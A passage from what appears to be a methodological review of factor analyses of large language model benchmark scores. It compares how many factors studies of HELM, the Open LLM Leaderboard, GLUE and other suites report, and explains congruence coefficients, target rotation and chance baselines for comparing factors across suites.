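| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 × 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Ilić | 1,232 × 22 | Kaiser, scree, MAP | 1 |
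| | | Parallel analysis | 2 |
| Kearns | 4,395 × 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 |

(The Bayesian information criterion rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. Kearns's 19 benchmarks are the separate tasks within BIG-Bench Hard.)

No two of these analyses used the same models and benchmarks, so the table can't show which rule is best. It does show that the number of factors depends partly on the rule and the sample size. A suite with 29 models and one with 4,395 could yield different numbers of factors even if the same abilities produced the scores in both.

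The right number of factors may also depend on the purpose. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explained almost 70% of the variance, and parallel analysis supported up to three components. The main experiments used three, but predictions were sometimes better with two, or with more than three. Zhu found that parallel analysis supported only one factor, yet several factors predicted left-out benchmarks better than a single average did, at least with linear methods.

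### One factor or two among 1,232 models

Ilić's analysis is the clearest case of rules for how many factors to keep disagreeing on one dataset. It used 22 tests: ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, TruthfulQA and 19 MMLU subjects. Parallel analysis suggested two factors, and the other three rules suggested one.

Ilić tried extracting two factors and found that they correlated at 0.8. Only TruthfulQA loaded mainly on the second factor, and the three tests that loaded noticeably on it had no obvious connection. With a different oblique rotation, only one test loaded noticeably on it. Adding the second factor raised the variance explained from 85.4% to 87%. Ilić judged the second factor unlikely to replicate and kept only one factor.

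Oddly, parallel analysis kept more factors here than Kaiser's rule. With 22 benchmarks, the second-largest random eigenvalue is almost always above 1, so on an ordinary correlation table parallel analysis should reject any second factor that fails Kaiser's rule. Ilić almost certainly used the version with communalities, where the random eigenvalues are close to 0. With 1,232 rows, even a very small factor can pass that test. Many of the rows were also models derived from the same base models, but parallel analysis assumes that the rows are independent.

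One factor is therefore the better summary of this table, mainly because no other benchmark in the suite behaved like TruthfulQA. Its loading on the general factor was only 0.57, so about two thirds of its variance lay elsewhere, and a single benchmark can't show whether that variance reflects an ability or noise. The correlation of 0.8 is a weaker reason, since two abilities can correlate at 0.8 and still have 36% of their variance unshared. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had a second benchmark that behaved like TruthfulQA, and the two formed a factor almost unrelated to how strictly models refuse harmful requests. Ilić's result shows that this suite can't support a second factor, though a suite with three or four tests of truthfulness might.

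### Fit indices and warning signs

Once the number of factors is fixed, fit indices measure how well the model reproduces the observed correlations. Four are common:

- SRMR (standardised root mean squared residual) is roughly the typical gap between an observed correlation and the one the model implies.
- RMSEA (root mean squared error of approximation) is √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))], or 0 if χ² is below df. Here χ² measures total misfit, N is the number of models, and df is the number of correlations minus the number of parameters used to explain them.
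- CFI (comparative fit index) is the share of misfit that the factors remove, starting from a model in which no benchmarks correlate.
- TLI (Tucker–Lewis index) is similar to CFI but penalises extra parameters more.

Under the usual guidelines, which Kearns gives, a model's fit is acceptable if its CFI is at least 0.90 and its RMSEA and SRMR are at most 0.10. It is excellent if the CFI is at least 0.95 and the RMSEA and SRMR are at most 0.06. Burnell and colleagues' three-factor model had a CFI of 0.70 and an RMSEA of 0.26, both well outside the acceptable range, and a TLI of 0.61.

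Burnell and colleagues attributed this misfit to their small sample, which is partly right. Misfit statistics run too high when there are few language models. Bartlett's standard correction suggests that even a true three-factor model would have an RMSEA of about 0.16 with 29 language models and 27 tasks. Sample size therefore leaves much of the misfit unexplained. The tasks may need more factors, or some may share a feature such as an answer format. Burnell and colleagues also ran a Bayesian analysis, which is less sensitive to small samples, and again found three factors with similar loadings. This makes the broad grouping of tasks more believable, although both analyses used the same 29 language models.

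A good fit can also be weak evidence for a model with few degrees of freedom. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reached a CFI of 0.97 with three factors, but their model of eight benchmarks has only 7 degrees of freedom, compared with 273 for HELM. Two of the three factors also depend mainly on two benchmarks each.

The number of models needed depends on the data. Psychologists often call samples under 100 poor, and some ask for at least five subjects per test. HELM has about one model per task. With 29 models, a correlation of 0.56 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.77. Ilić defended a second analysis, which used 88 models, by citing research showing that smaller samples can work when communalities are above 0.6 and each factor has many tests. Language model benchmarks often meet the first condition. In Maimon and colleagues' solution, every communality was at least 0.62, but fitting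 eight factors to 60 models produces high communalities fairly easily.

A loading above 1 also warrants a closer look. It is impossible with uncorrelated factors, because it implies a negative error variance, but it can be legitimate with correlated factors if the communality is below 1. TruthfulQA has loadings of −0.15, −0.06 and 1.03 on HELM's comprehension, language-modelling and reasoning factors. Given the reported correlations between the factors, these loadings imply a communality of about 0.91, which leaves 9% of the variance for error. BBQ's loading of 1.01 gives a communality of about 0.98, which is possible but hard to believe for a benchmark on which so few of the early models did well. In Zhu's data, one loading reached 1.01 when the analysis extracted three factors, two more than parallel analysis supported.

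### Settings to fix in advance

With this many options, an analyst who sees the results before choosing can usually find a combination that makes two suites agree. Zhu wrote the analysis plan an hour before downloading the data and later listed every departure from it. One hypothesis required the first factor's share to drop by at least 15 percentage points. It dropped by 14.9, and Zhu reported that the test had failed.

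A comparison of two suites needs the same kind of plan, with the settings below applied to both. If one suite has many more models, using the same rule for the number of factors is not enough, and the analyst should also draw equally large samples of models from both. If the rule still gives different numbers of factors, the analyst should compare the suites at each number, because the number kept can change the factors themselves. In Maimon and colleagues' results, cutting the eight factors to six or seven merged some skills and turned the solution by 43 to 60 degrees, while adding one or two factors turned the original eight by at most 26 degrees.

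| Setting | Main analysis | Check to report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing scores | Complete rows, if few models are lost | A method that uses incomplete rows |
| Accuracy scores | Logit corrected for guessing, with a fixed value for scores at or below chance | Raw accuracy |
| Scale | Standardised, with higher always better | None needed |
| Correlation | Pearson | Spearman |
| Extraction | Common factors by maximum likelihood | Principal axis factoring |
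| Rotation | Oblimin, with the correlations between factors | Unrotated first factor |
| Number of factors | Parallel analysis with communalities, 95th percentile, 1,000 random tables | One factor more and one fewer |
| Variance explained | Share of total variance | Share of common variance |

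## The factors reported for each benchmark suite

Published analyses differ on most of these settings, and some also calculate "variance explained" in different ways.

### Suites that gave a single factor

Ilić made the most direct comparison of two suites by running the same analysis (rank correlations, principal axis factoring, no rotation) on the Open LLM Leaderboard and GLUE. In both, the first factor explained about 85% of the variance and the average correlation between tests was 0.84. Ilić described the GLUE figures as an exact replication.

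The factors explain similar shares of the variance in the two suites because the average correlations are similar. When a single factor accounts for the correlations in a table, its share of the variance is close to the average correlation, so two tables that average 0.84 will both give a factor of about 85%. The figures also can't establish that the factor is the same in both suites, because the suites have no tests in common and Ilić did not match models that appear on both.

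On GLUE, the loadings run from 0.78 for WNLI, a set of pronoun puzzles, to 0.98 for MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. MultiNLI fills two of the ten columns, with questions drawn from different kinds of text. On the leaderboard, MMLU's marketing and miscellaneous questions both load at 0.98. The lowest loadings are for TruthfulQA (0.57), college mathematics (0.74) and global facts (0.78). Models' scores also varied least on these three tests, with standard deviations below 8 points, so noise may have lowered the loadings.

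Ilić reports 22 tests in the text, but the table of loadings lists 23, of which 20 are MMLU subjects. College mathematics is the only mathematics test among them because Ilić's filter for near-chance scores removed the others, so a mathematics factor could not have appeared. Ilić had expected several narrower abilities beneath the general factor and left open whether later studies would find them.

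More recent models also produce one factor, at least on the ten Artificial Analysis benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. Judging by the paper's references, these are:

- MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, which ask difficult academic questions;
- AIME 2025, a mathematics competition;
- LiveCodeBench, SciCode and Terminal-Bench, which involve coding or working at a command line;
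- IFBench (following instructions), τ²-Bench (customer service with tools) and a test of reasoning over long documents.

Three coding benchmarks are enough to form a programming factor, but parallel analysis supported only one factor in total. This result is weak evidence against a separate programming ability because a second factor would have had difficulty passing the test. If the first factor explains 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks, the other nine eigenvalues add up to at most 2.5. On an ordinary correlation table of this size, the second eigenvalue would have to exceed roughly 1.3 to pass, which is more than half of the remaining variance. Zhu's single factor came from the same company's results, so it is not independent support for the one-factor result.

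The study treats its single factor as a limitation of current benchmarks and proposes new tests adapted from clinical psychology. Across ten models, the average score on the new tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. One of the new tests, an image-based test of abstract reasoning, correlated with that benchmark average at only 0.09. Even with all ten models, the 95% confidence interval for this correlation runs from about −0.57 to 0.68, so it is unclear whether the test measures something separate.

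### One dominant factor in Danish

Holm, Hansen and Nielsen (2024), in *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models*, built a suite of eight tests in Danish, including the Danish citizenship exam, news summaries, sentiment analysis and 125 hand-translated HellaSwag questions. Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis both kept one factor from 83 models' scores. The citizenship exam had the highest loading.

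The paper gives three figures for how much variance this dimension explains: 95% in the abstract, 93% in a table of results, and 75% for the first principal component. No single factor can explain more of the total variance than the first principal component does, so the two higher figures must measure something else. The table's percentages for the first and second factors add up to exactly 100%, which suggests that they are shares of common variance. The 75% is therefore the figure to compare with Ilić's 85%.

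Holm and colleagues also ran the analysis on results from four other collections, as they stood in January 2025. ScandEval is a suite of language tests covering Danish and several other languages. The percentages below are again best read as shares of common variance.

| Suite | Models × tests | First factor | Second factor | Kaiser's rule | Parallel analysis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
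| Danish suite | 83 × 8 | 93% | 7% | 1 | 1 |
| ScandEval, Danish only | 199 × 8 | 88% | 12% | 1 | 2 |
| ScandEval, full | 199 × 24 | 77% | 16% | 2 | 2 |
| HELM Lite | 90 × 10 | 78% | 19% | 2 | 2 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 2,859 × 6 | 97% | 3% | 1 | 2 |

This is the widest comparison of suites under one method, and the two ScandEval rows are especially useful because they have the same number of models. With 24 tests instead of 8, the first factor's share fell from 88% to 77%, and Kaiser's rule gave two factors instead of one. More varied tests seem to make a second factor easier to find.

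HELM Lite also has two factors by both rules. Burnell and colleagues found three in the original HELM, and HELM Lite has no next-word prediction, so we would expect two if the comprehension and reasoning factors remained. But Holm and colleagues published loadings only for the Danish suite, so the second HELM Lite factor could equally be something else. They also don't specify which version of the Open LLM Leaderboard they used, though version 2 was live in January 2025.

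One of the researchers' results is a good reason not to equate general factors from different suites. A model's average score on the Danish tests correlated at only about 0.5 with its standing on HELM Lite (12 shared models) and on the Open LLM Leaderboard (15 shared models). Both confidence intervals are wide, running from about zero or below to 0.8. Still, Danish and English suites could each have a dominant first factor and rank models rather differently. The researchers caution that their choice of tests shapes every conclusion, that all eight datasets are small, and that the best models score close to 100% on the citizenship exam.

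### A second factor on the same leaderboard

In 2024, Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, returned to version 1 of the Open LLM Leaderboard with more mathematics. They analysed 591 models, after removing many near-duplicates, and 12 tests. They chose the tests to represent four abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, which developed from Carroll's hierarchy of human abilities:

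| Ability | Tests |
| --- | --- |
| Fluid reasoning | HellaSwag, GSM8K, a set of elementary mathematics questions |
| Quantitative knowledge | Three other sets of mathematics questions |
| Reading and writing | WinoGrande, European history, US history |
| Specialist knowledge | Three mixtures of MMLU subjects (ethics and law, health, miscellaneous) |

All the correlations were positive, with an average of 0.73. The planned model, with a general factor above the four abilities, failed because it gave two of the abilities negative residual variances, which are impossible.

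The published correlations show why these groups didn't work. HellaSwag correlates at 0.95 with WinoGrande, a reading test, but at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the other two reasoning tests. The three reading tests correlate slightly more with the knowledge tests (0.93 on average) than with each other (0.91). This isn't surprising, since a model can answer many history questions from knowledge as well as from the passage provided. The lowest correlation in the table (0.35) is between two sets of questions from MMLU's elementary mathematics subject, one of which the researchers had assigned to reasoning and the other to quantitative knowledge. Each set has about 50 questions or fewer, so noise may partly explain the low correlation.

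Exploratory analysis did not clearly establish the number of factors. Parallel analysis supported one factor, but a one-factor model fitted poorly, with a TLI of 0.81. Adding a second factor raised the TLI only to 0.87 and gave HellaSwag a loading of 1.07. Ilić and Gignac then tried a bifactor model, in which every test depends on a general factor and some tests also depend on a second factor, uncorrelated with the first. The second factor covered the six knowledge and reading tests. They also allowed three pairs of tests to correlate beyond what these factors explained: HellaSwag with WinoGrande, the two history tests, and two of the mathematics sets.

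The final model fitted well by most measures (CFI 0.98, TLI 0.98, SRMR 0.03), but its RMSEA of 0.089 was above the researchers' limit of 0.08. The general factor explained 65.6% of the variance, and the knowledge and reading tests had an average loading of 0.50 on the second factor. Because the researchers chose this model after seeing where other factor models failed, it should be treated as a hypothesis to test on new data. They got very similar results with two larger samples of language models, but those samples came from the same download.

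The general factor in this model also differs in kind from Ilić's earlier one. Six tests depend on the general factor alone, and five of them are mathematics tests. The test with the highest loading, 0.96, mixes statistics, algebra and econometrics. The first principal component of the same correlations explains about 76% of the variance. The knowledge tests load highest on it, at 0.97 to 0.98, while the mixed statistics test loads at about 0.89. The general factor of these 12 tests therefore leans towards mathematics or knowledge depending on the model, so comparing it with another suite's general factor requires fitting the same model to both.

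Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability", partly because their suite has no spatial tests. They leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning skill a model acquired from training on similar material.

### General, reasoning and programming components

The first principal component that Ruan and colleagues extracted explains nearly 80% of the variance and is a weighted average of all their benchmarks. They interpret the second as reasoning, because it emphasises mathematics and coding, and the third as programming. Together, the three explain about 97% of the variance. A separate analysis of instruction-tuned models gave similar results.

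The second and third components together explain only about 17% of the variance. If the benchmarks were standardised, their eigenvalues add up to about 1.4, so Kaiser's rule would keep at most one of them. Each component must be uncorrelated with those before it, so a model's score on the second component measures whether it is better at mathematics and coding than its overall performance would predict. A weak model can therefore score higher than a strong one. This is narrower than "reasoning capability" suggests.

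This matters less for prediction, which was their main purpose. They warn that the analysis depends heavily on which models and benchmarks go into it. They also describe Ilić's single factor and the three HELM factors as consistent with their own results. This is loosely right, since a few dimensions are enough to summarise each table, but the dimensions have different loadings and do not represent the same abilities.

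### Three factors in HELM

The 27 HELM tasks that Burnell and colleagues analysed are much less uniform than the leaderboard tests, and some of their correlations are close to zero. For example, TruthfulQA correlates with the grammar test BLiMP at −0.05, and the bias test BBQ correlates with IMDB, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative, at 0.06. The main tasks on each of the three factors are as follows.

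| Factor | Tasks with high loadings | Variance explained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comprehension | XSUM 0.91, HellaSwag 0.88, NarrativeQA 0.86, IMDB 0.84, WikiFact 0.82 | 33% |
| Reasoning | TruthfulQA 1.03, BBQ 1.01, GSM8K 0.96, synthetic reasoning (in words) 0.88, MATH 0.86 | 31% |
| Language modelling | TwitterAAE 1.00, ICE 0.90, The Pile 0.88, BLiMP 0.80 | 17% |

(NarrativeQA asks about books and film scripts, and WikiFact tests factual knowledge. TwitterAAE, ICE and The Pile are the three collections of text for next-word prediction.)

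The paper numbers its factors differently in its variance table and its table of loadings. The variance table gives 33%, 31% and 17% for factors 1, 2 and 3, but in the table of loadings, factor 2 is language modelling and factor 3 is reasoning. Matching them by number would attribute 31% of the variance to language modelling, which can't be right because only four of the 27 tasks load on it above 0.5.

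The squared loadings add up to 7.75 for comprehension, 7.40 for reasoning and 4.10 for language modelling, or 29%, 27% and 15% of the total variance in the 27 tasks. Because the factors correlate, they also explain some variance jointly. Adding each factor's share of this joint variance raises the figures to 33%, 31% and 17%, which match the published ones.

Comprehension correlates with reasoning at 0.51 and with language modelling at 0.43. Reasoning and language modelling correlate at only 0.22, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Instruction-tuned models tended to have higher reasoning scores (a correlation of 0.44) and lower language-modelling scores (−0.50). This is some of the better evidence that HELM contains at least two distinct dimensions.

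The name "reasoning" is less well supported. Before interpreting the factors, one of the researchers had labelled each task with the main ability it seemed to require. CivilComments, which asks models to detect toxic comments, was labelled "comprehension" but loads on the reasoning factor at 0.83. TruthfulQA, labelled "knowledge", has the highest loading of all. Questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam, load at only 0.46, and two tests of deduction, bAbI and Dyck, load at 0.40 and 0.28. Burnell and colleagues suggest that the factor may mainly represent complex inductive reasoning. It may also depend heavily on two OpenAI models that scored far higher than the rest on these tasks.

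The Bayesian check, which did not fix the number of factors in advance, found the same three groups. It is less detailed than the main analysis because it assigns each task to at most one factor. MMLU, for instance, loads on both reasoning (0.64) and comprehension (0.45) in the main analysis, but only on reasoning (0.95) in the Bayesian version. Some loadings also changed considerably. IMDB's loading on comprehension fell from 0.84 to 0.33, and CNN/DailyMail's fell from 0.85 to 0.47. The Bayesian version did not assign the LSAT questions to any group.

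Besides the small sample and poor fit, Burnell and colleagues note that HELM's designers often chose tasks for their format, such as question answering, rather than for the ability they require. They also note that naming factors is partly subjective and that HELM omits abilities such as creative writing. Their suggestion of only three main abilities therefore applies to HELM, and adding different tasks could reveal more abilities.

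### Eight factors from 44 tasks

In *IQ Test for LLMs*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) assembled a larger and more varied collection of 25 classification tasks and 19 tasks in which the model writes its own answer. They tested instruction-tuned models and rotated the factors with varimax. They used language models to draft names for the factors from descriptions of the main tasks, then edited the names.

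| Factor | Tasks with the highest loadings |
| --- | --- |
| 1. General language understanding | QQP 0.86, MRPC 0.85, WNLI 0.83, IMDB 0.83 |
| 2. Fine-grained entailment and bias | QNLI 0.92, RTE 0.89, BBQ 0.73, MMLU 0.64 |
| 3. Document reading and summarising | CoQA 0.88, XSUM 0.86, SQuAD 0.85, HotpotQA 0.84 |
| 4. Truthful instruction following | TruthfulQA 0.77, bAbI 0.58 |
| 5. Specialist knowledge | BoolQ 0.84, MedQA 0.80, OpenbookQA 0.68, LegalBench 0.50 |
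| 6. Social and ethical judgement | None above 0.38 |
| 7. Precision | SQuALITY 0.78, MATH 0.49, QuALITY 0.41 |
| 8. Graduate-level reasoning | GPQA 0.68, synthetic reasoning 0.42, TriviaQA 0.42 |

Only factors 1, 2, 3 and 5 have at least three tasks with loadings of 0.5 or more. Factor 4 has two, factors 7 and 8 have one each, and factor 6 has none. A replication should concentrate on the four well-defined factors.

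Even the better-defined factors may not be abilities. In the main text, the researchers argue that the factors reflect deeper demands than a task's format. For example, GPQA and TriviaQA both ask questions, but GPQA loads mainly on factor 8, while the researchers place TriviaQA with the document tasks. In an appendix, however, they report that the important tasks for most factors do cluster by format, with classification on factors 1, 2 and 6 and written answers on factors 3, 4 and 7. One language model, DeepSeek-R1, graded all the written answers. If it favoured a certain style, models that write in that style would score higher on many of these tasks, which could produce a factor or strengthen an existing one.

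Another reason for caution is that the same GLUE tasks loaded on one factor in one analysis and on two in another. In Ilić's analysis, all the GLUE tasks loaded on one factor at 0.78 or more. Seven of them are also in this collection, where five load mainly on factor 1 (QQP, MRPC, WNLI, MultiNLI and SST-2) and two on factor 2 (QNLI and RTE). The difference may come from the models or from the varimax rotation.

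In July 2026, Maimon and colleagues published a revised version, *From Benchmarks to Skills*, in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*. It keeps the 60 models, 44 tasks and eight factors. It mainly adds the comparison with principal components and a test on newer models, which the factors describe less accurately. It also puts less emphasis on the idea of an "IQ test" and more on the finding that a few dimensions summarise many tasks.

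Two errors in the revised text could mislead readers. An appendix lists GSM8K under factor 1, but its published loadings are on factors 5 and 7. The literature review describes the HELM factors as linguistic understanding, reasoning and memorisation, but Burnell and colleagues reported no memorisation factor. The original tables of loadings are more reliable on both points.

Maimon and colleagues present their factors as a refinement of earlier ones that splits broad abilities such as "language understanding" into several narrower skills. At least 16 tasks appear in both their collection and HELM, so we can trace how each HELM factor maps onto the new ones.

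| Main factor in HELM | Shared tasks | Main factor among the eight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comprehension | XSUM, CNN/DailyMail, QuAC | Document reading and summarising |
| Comprehension | HellaSwag, IMDB | General language understanding |
| Comprehension | BoolQ, OpenbookQA | Specialist knowledge |
| Reasoning | BBQ, MMLU | Fine-grained entailment and bias |
| Reasoning | Synthetic reasoning, LegalSupport | Graduate-level reasoning |
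| Reasoning | TruthfulQA | Truthful instruction following |
| Reasoning | GSM8K | Specialist knowledge |
| Reasoning | MATH | Precision |
| Language modelling | BLiMP | Fine-grained entailment and bias |

(The sixteenth task, bAbI, had no clear main factor in HELM. LegalSupport, which tests legal reasoning, loads almost equally on HELM's reasoning and comprehension factors.)

The idea that the eight factors subdivide broader abilities fits comprehension fairly well, since its seven shared tasks fall into three sensible groups. It fits reasoning badly, since its seven tasks are spread over five factors, one of which also includes two of the comprehension tasks. If the idea were right, factors from the same ability should correlate with each other, but the varimax rotation forces all correlations between factors to be zero. Repeating the analysis with an oblique rotation, which allows factors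 to correlate, would be a simple way to test the idea.

### The results side by side

To make the results comparable, the last column of the next table gives the share of total variance that the largest unrotated factor or component explains. The figures for HELM, the 2024 leaderboard and Zhu are calculated from published loadings, correlations or eigenvalues. The others come directly from the papers.

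| Analysis | Suite | Models × benchmarks | Method | Factors reported | Largest dimension |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burnell and colleagues | HELM | 29 × 27 | Maximum likelihood, oblimin | Comprehension, reasoning, language modelling | 58% |
| Ilić | Open LLM version 1 | 1,232 × 22 | Principal axis, unrotated | General | 85% |
| Ilić | GLUE | 88 × 10 | Principal axis, unrotated | General | 85% |
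| Ilić and Gignac | Open LLM version 1 | 591 × 12 | Bifactor model | General; knowledge and reading | 76% |
| Ruan and colleagues | Observational-scaling | 77 × 8 | Principal components | General, reasoning, programming | 80% |
| Maimon and colleagues | Their own | 60 × 44 | Principal axis, varimax | Eight, listed above | Not reported |
| Holm and colleagues | Danish suite | 83 × 8 | Factor analysis | General | 75% |
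| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | Artificial Analysis | 156 × 10 | Principal axis | General | 75% |
| Zhu | Artificial Analysis | 96 × 12 | Maximum likelihood | General, by parallel analysis | 79% |

The results are more similar in variance explained than in number of factors. Every analysis that reports the variance explained has one dimension that accounts for more than half of it, and in all but HELM that dimension accounts for at least 75%. HELM is an exception even without rotation, since its second and third unrotated factors together explain about 22% of the variance, compared with 17% for the second and third components of Ruan and colleagues, although components also include variance specific to a single benchmark.

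HELM's more varied tasks probably explain part of the gap between 58% and 85%, but the models differ too, so the table cannot show how large that part is.

Beyond the first dimension, the most consistent finding is a division between mathematics and a mixture of reading, knowledge and common sense. GSM8K and MATH are on a different factor from HellaSwag and the reading tasks in HELM. In the 2024 leaderboard analysis, the knowledge and reading tests share a factor that the mathematics tests don't depend on. In Ruan and colleagues' analysis, the second component separates models that are unusually good at mathematics and coding from the rest. The analyses that found only a general factor could hardly have detected this division, because GLUE and the Danish suite have no mathematics tests, Ilić's leaderboard table has one, and the ten Artificial Analysis benchmarks appear to include only one.

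The three results are not independent, since all use HellaSwag and at least part of MMLU, two or perhaps all three use GSM8K, and two draw on the same leaderboard. The larger collection of Maimon and colleagues gives only partial support, because MATH and GSM8K are separate from document reading there but do not form their own factor.

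## Measuring whether two suites give the same factors

Three analyses seem to separate mathematics from reading in the same way, but the only evidence so far is that their lists of high-loading benchmarks look similar. Comparing the factors numerically requires the two suites to have something in common, and the right measure depends on what they share.

| What the suites share | What to compare | Main danger |
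| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmarks | Loadings of the shared benchmarks | General factors look alike whatever their loadings |
| Models | The models' factor scores | Too few shared models |
| Benchmarks, with large groups of different models | Loadings and intercepts, in a test of measurement invariance | The test needs large samples |
| Neither | The content of the benchmarks | Names and descriptions can mislead |

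No published study seems to report a congruence coefficient between factors from two language model benchmark suites. Maimon and colleagues used the coefficient only within their own collection. Holm and colleagues compared suites by correlating models' overall scores rather than comparing factors. The cross-suite coefficients below are new calculations from published loadings.

### The congruence coefficient

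Suppose two suites share p benchmarks. A factor from one suite has loadings x₁ to xₚ on them, and a factor from the other has loadings y₁ to yₚ. Tucker's congruence coefficient is

φ = Σxᵢyᵢ / √(Σxᵢ² × Σyᵢ²)

The congruence coefficient is the cosine of the angle between the two columns of loadings, so it runs from −1 to 1. It depends on the proportions among the loadings in each column, not their overall size. Loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 have a congruence of 1 with loadings of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.05, although the second factor explains only a quarter as much variance.

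By the usual thresholds, a congruence coefficient of 0.85 to 0.94 means fair similarity, and 0.95 or more means the factors are equal. A coefficient of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees, and 0.85 to about 32 degrees. According to *semanticfa* (2026), which describes software for analysing questionnaires, the thresholds come from experienced factor analysts' ratings of the similarity of loading patterns on 15 or 20 variables, so they are only approximate for other numbers of variables. *A Modified Tucker's Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching* calls the interpretation quite arbitrary and notes that researchers have proposed various cut-offs between 0.80 and 0.95.

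Burnell and colleagues analysed the same HELM scores with two methods. Across all 27 tasks, the congruence between their main solution and their Bayesian one is 0.92 for comprehension, 0.92 for reasoning and 0.88 for language modelling, counting loadings that the Bayesian solution leaves out as zero. All three values are below the 0.95 threshold for "equal" factors, even though the models and benchmarks are identical. Two separate suites could therefore miss that threshold just because the analysts used different methods.

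### Why general factors nearly always agree

Here are two invented general factors on five shared benchmarks:

| Benchmark | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suite P | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Suite Q | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The products add up to 3.33 and the squares in each row add up to 3.49, so the congruence is 3.33 / 3.49, or 0.95. By the usual threshold, the factors are equal. But a different benchmark is the outlier in each suite, and the ordinary correlation between the two rows is −0.25.

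The coefficients differ because a correlation subtracts the mean of each row first and congruence does not. If m and s are the mean and standard deviation of each set of loadings, and r is their correlation, then

φ = (m₁m₂ + r s₁s₂) / √[(m₁² + s₁²)(m₂² + s₂²)]

In the example, both means are 0.82 and both standard deviations are 0.16. The product of the means is 0.67 and the product of the standard deviations is only 0.026, so r hardly affects the result. When all the loadings are high, congruence mostly reflects that they are high.

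Real general factors have the same problem. The 23 loadings Ilić published for the Open LLM Leaderboard average 0.92, and their congruence with a column of 23 identical loadings is 0.995. A second suite could therefore pass the test for equality without containing any information about which benchmarks depend more on the general factor.

Krakauer ran into this problem when measuring how much the first principal component rotated as newer models were added to the data. On four benchmarks it never rotated more than 0.57 degrees at a time, and Krakauer called the general factor structurally invariant. But all four weights stayed between 0.48 and 0.52. Any two sets of weights in that range are at most about 5 degrees apart, so their congruence must be at least 0.996. With GPQA added, the largest rotation was 6.4 degrees, which is still a congruence of 0.99.

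The simplest remedy is to report the ordinary correlation between the loadings next to the congruence. An analyst can also remove the general factor and compare the remainders, though this can mislead if the general factor is a principal component. After removing it from five benchmarks, Krakauer found an average correlation of −0.24 between the remainders and took this as a sign of specialised abilities beneath the general one. But if a component weights p benchmarks equally, the remainders for each model must add up to zero, which forces their average correlation to about −1/(p − 1), or −0.25 for five benchmarks. The correlations between individual pairs are more informative than the average, and the remainders of MATH and GPQA correlated at 0.59.

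### Pairing factors and rotating them to a target

Software may list the same factors in a different order or reverse their signs. With several factors per suite, the analyst should therefore calculate the congruence of every pair of factors across the two suites, reverse signs where needed and choose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total congruence. Picking the best match for each factor separately is easier, but it can match two factors to the same one.

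The results should include the congruence coefficient for each matched pair of factors, because an average doesn't show which matches are weak. *semanticfa* compared five factors derived from the wording of 50 personality questions with five derived from people's answers. The average congruence was 0.744, but three of the matches were fairly close and two were weak.

Pairing the factors well may not be enough, because two solutions can differ only in their rotation. When Kearns analysed BIG-Bench Hard accuracy scores, the two largest factors explained 72% and 16% of the common variance. After a logit transformation of the same scores, the three largest explained 41%, 37% and 14%. If these results came from two suites, comparing them factor by factor might suggest different capabilities, although some of the difference could come from how the axes were rotated.

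Target rotation, also called Procrustes rotation, rotates one factor solution to fit the other as closely as possible. Let A and B hold the shared benchmarks' loadings in the two suites, with one row per benchmark and one column per factor. The analyst looks for the matrix T that brings BT closest to A. For an orthogonal rotation, the singular value decomposition BᵀA = UDVᵀ gives T = UVᵀ.

Rotation can create the agreement it is supposed to measure. An orthogonal rotation of k factors has k(k − 1)/2 adjustable angles, which is 15 for six factors and 28 for eight. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), a study of how people ask chatbots for advice, rotated six factors and warned that the 15 free parameters could absorb real differences.

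Oblique target rotation, which lets the factors correlate, is riskier still. In its simplest form, it regresses each column of A on all k columns of B. Unrelated columns would account for about k/p of the sum of squares by chance, so the congruence after rotation would be around √(k/p). HELM and the observational-scaling dataset share four benchmarks and have three factors or components each, so even unrelated loadings would give a congruence of about 0.87 after rotation, which counts as fair. With only three shared benchmarks, the congruence would almost always be exactly 1. For eight factors and the 16 tasks that HELM shares with the collection of Maimon and colleagues, the chance level is about 0.71.

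If the suites share enough benchmarks, the analyst can choose the rotation using half of them and calculate the congruence on the other half. Otherwise, the analyst should report the congruence coefficients before and after rotation, so that readers can see how much of the agreement came from the rotation.

Maimon and colleagues used target rotation to test how stable their eight factors were. The factors moved by less than 14 degrees when they removed 30% of the models, and by at most 2.4 degrees when they removed one task. These results are reassuring for one collection, but new data would be a harder test, because the reduced tables still shared 42 of 60 models or 43 of 44 tasks with the full table.

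Principal angles compare the whole spaces that two sets of factors span. The analyst should report the largest angle as well as the smallest, because the smallest will be near zero even if the two suites share only a general factor.

### Comparing the result with chance

Rotation and mostly positive loadings both raise congruence, so a value such as 0.90 means little without a baseline. Korth and Tucker (1975) used simulations in *The Distribution of Chance Congruence Coefficients from Simulated Data* to show what values arise by chance. An analyst can run similar simulations for a particular pair of suites.

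*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which tested whether language models can stand in for human survey respondents, uses a permutation test that also works for benchmarks. The test shuffles the item labels in one set of loadings 500 times and recalculates the congruence each time. If k of the shuffled values are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (k + 1)/501. Shuffling doesn't change the loading values, so a high average loading raises the shuffled congruences as well as the real one.

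In the invented example above, the congruence is 1 if the two low loadings fall on the same benchmark and 0.95 if they don't. The observed 0.95 is therefore the lowest congruence that any order of the loadings could give.

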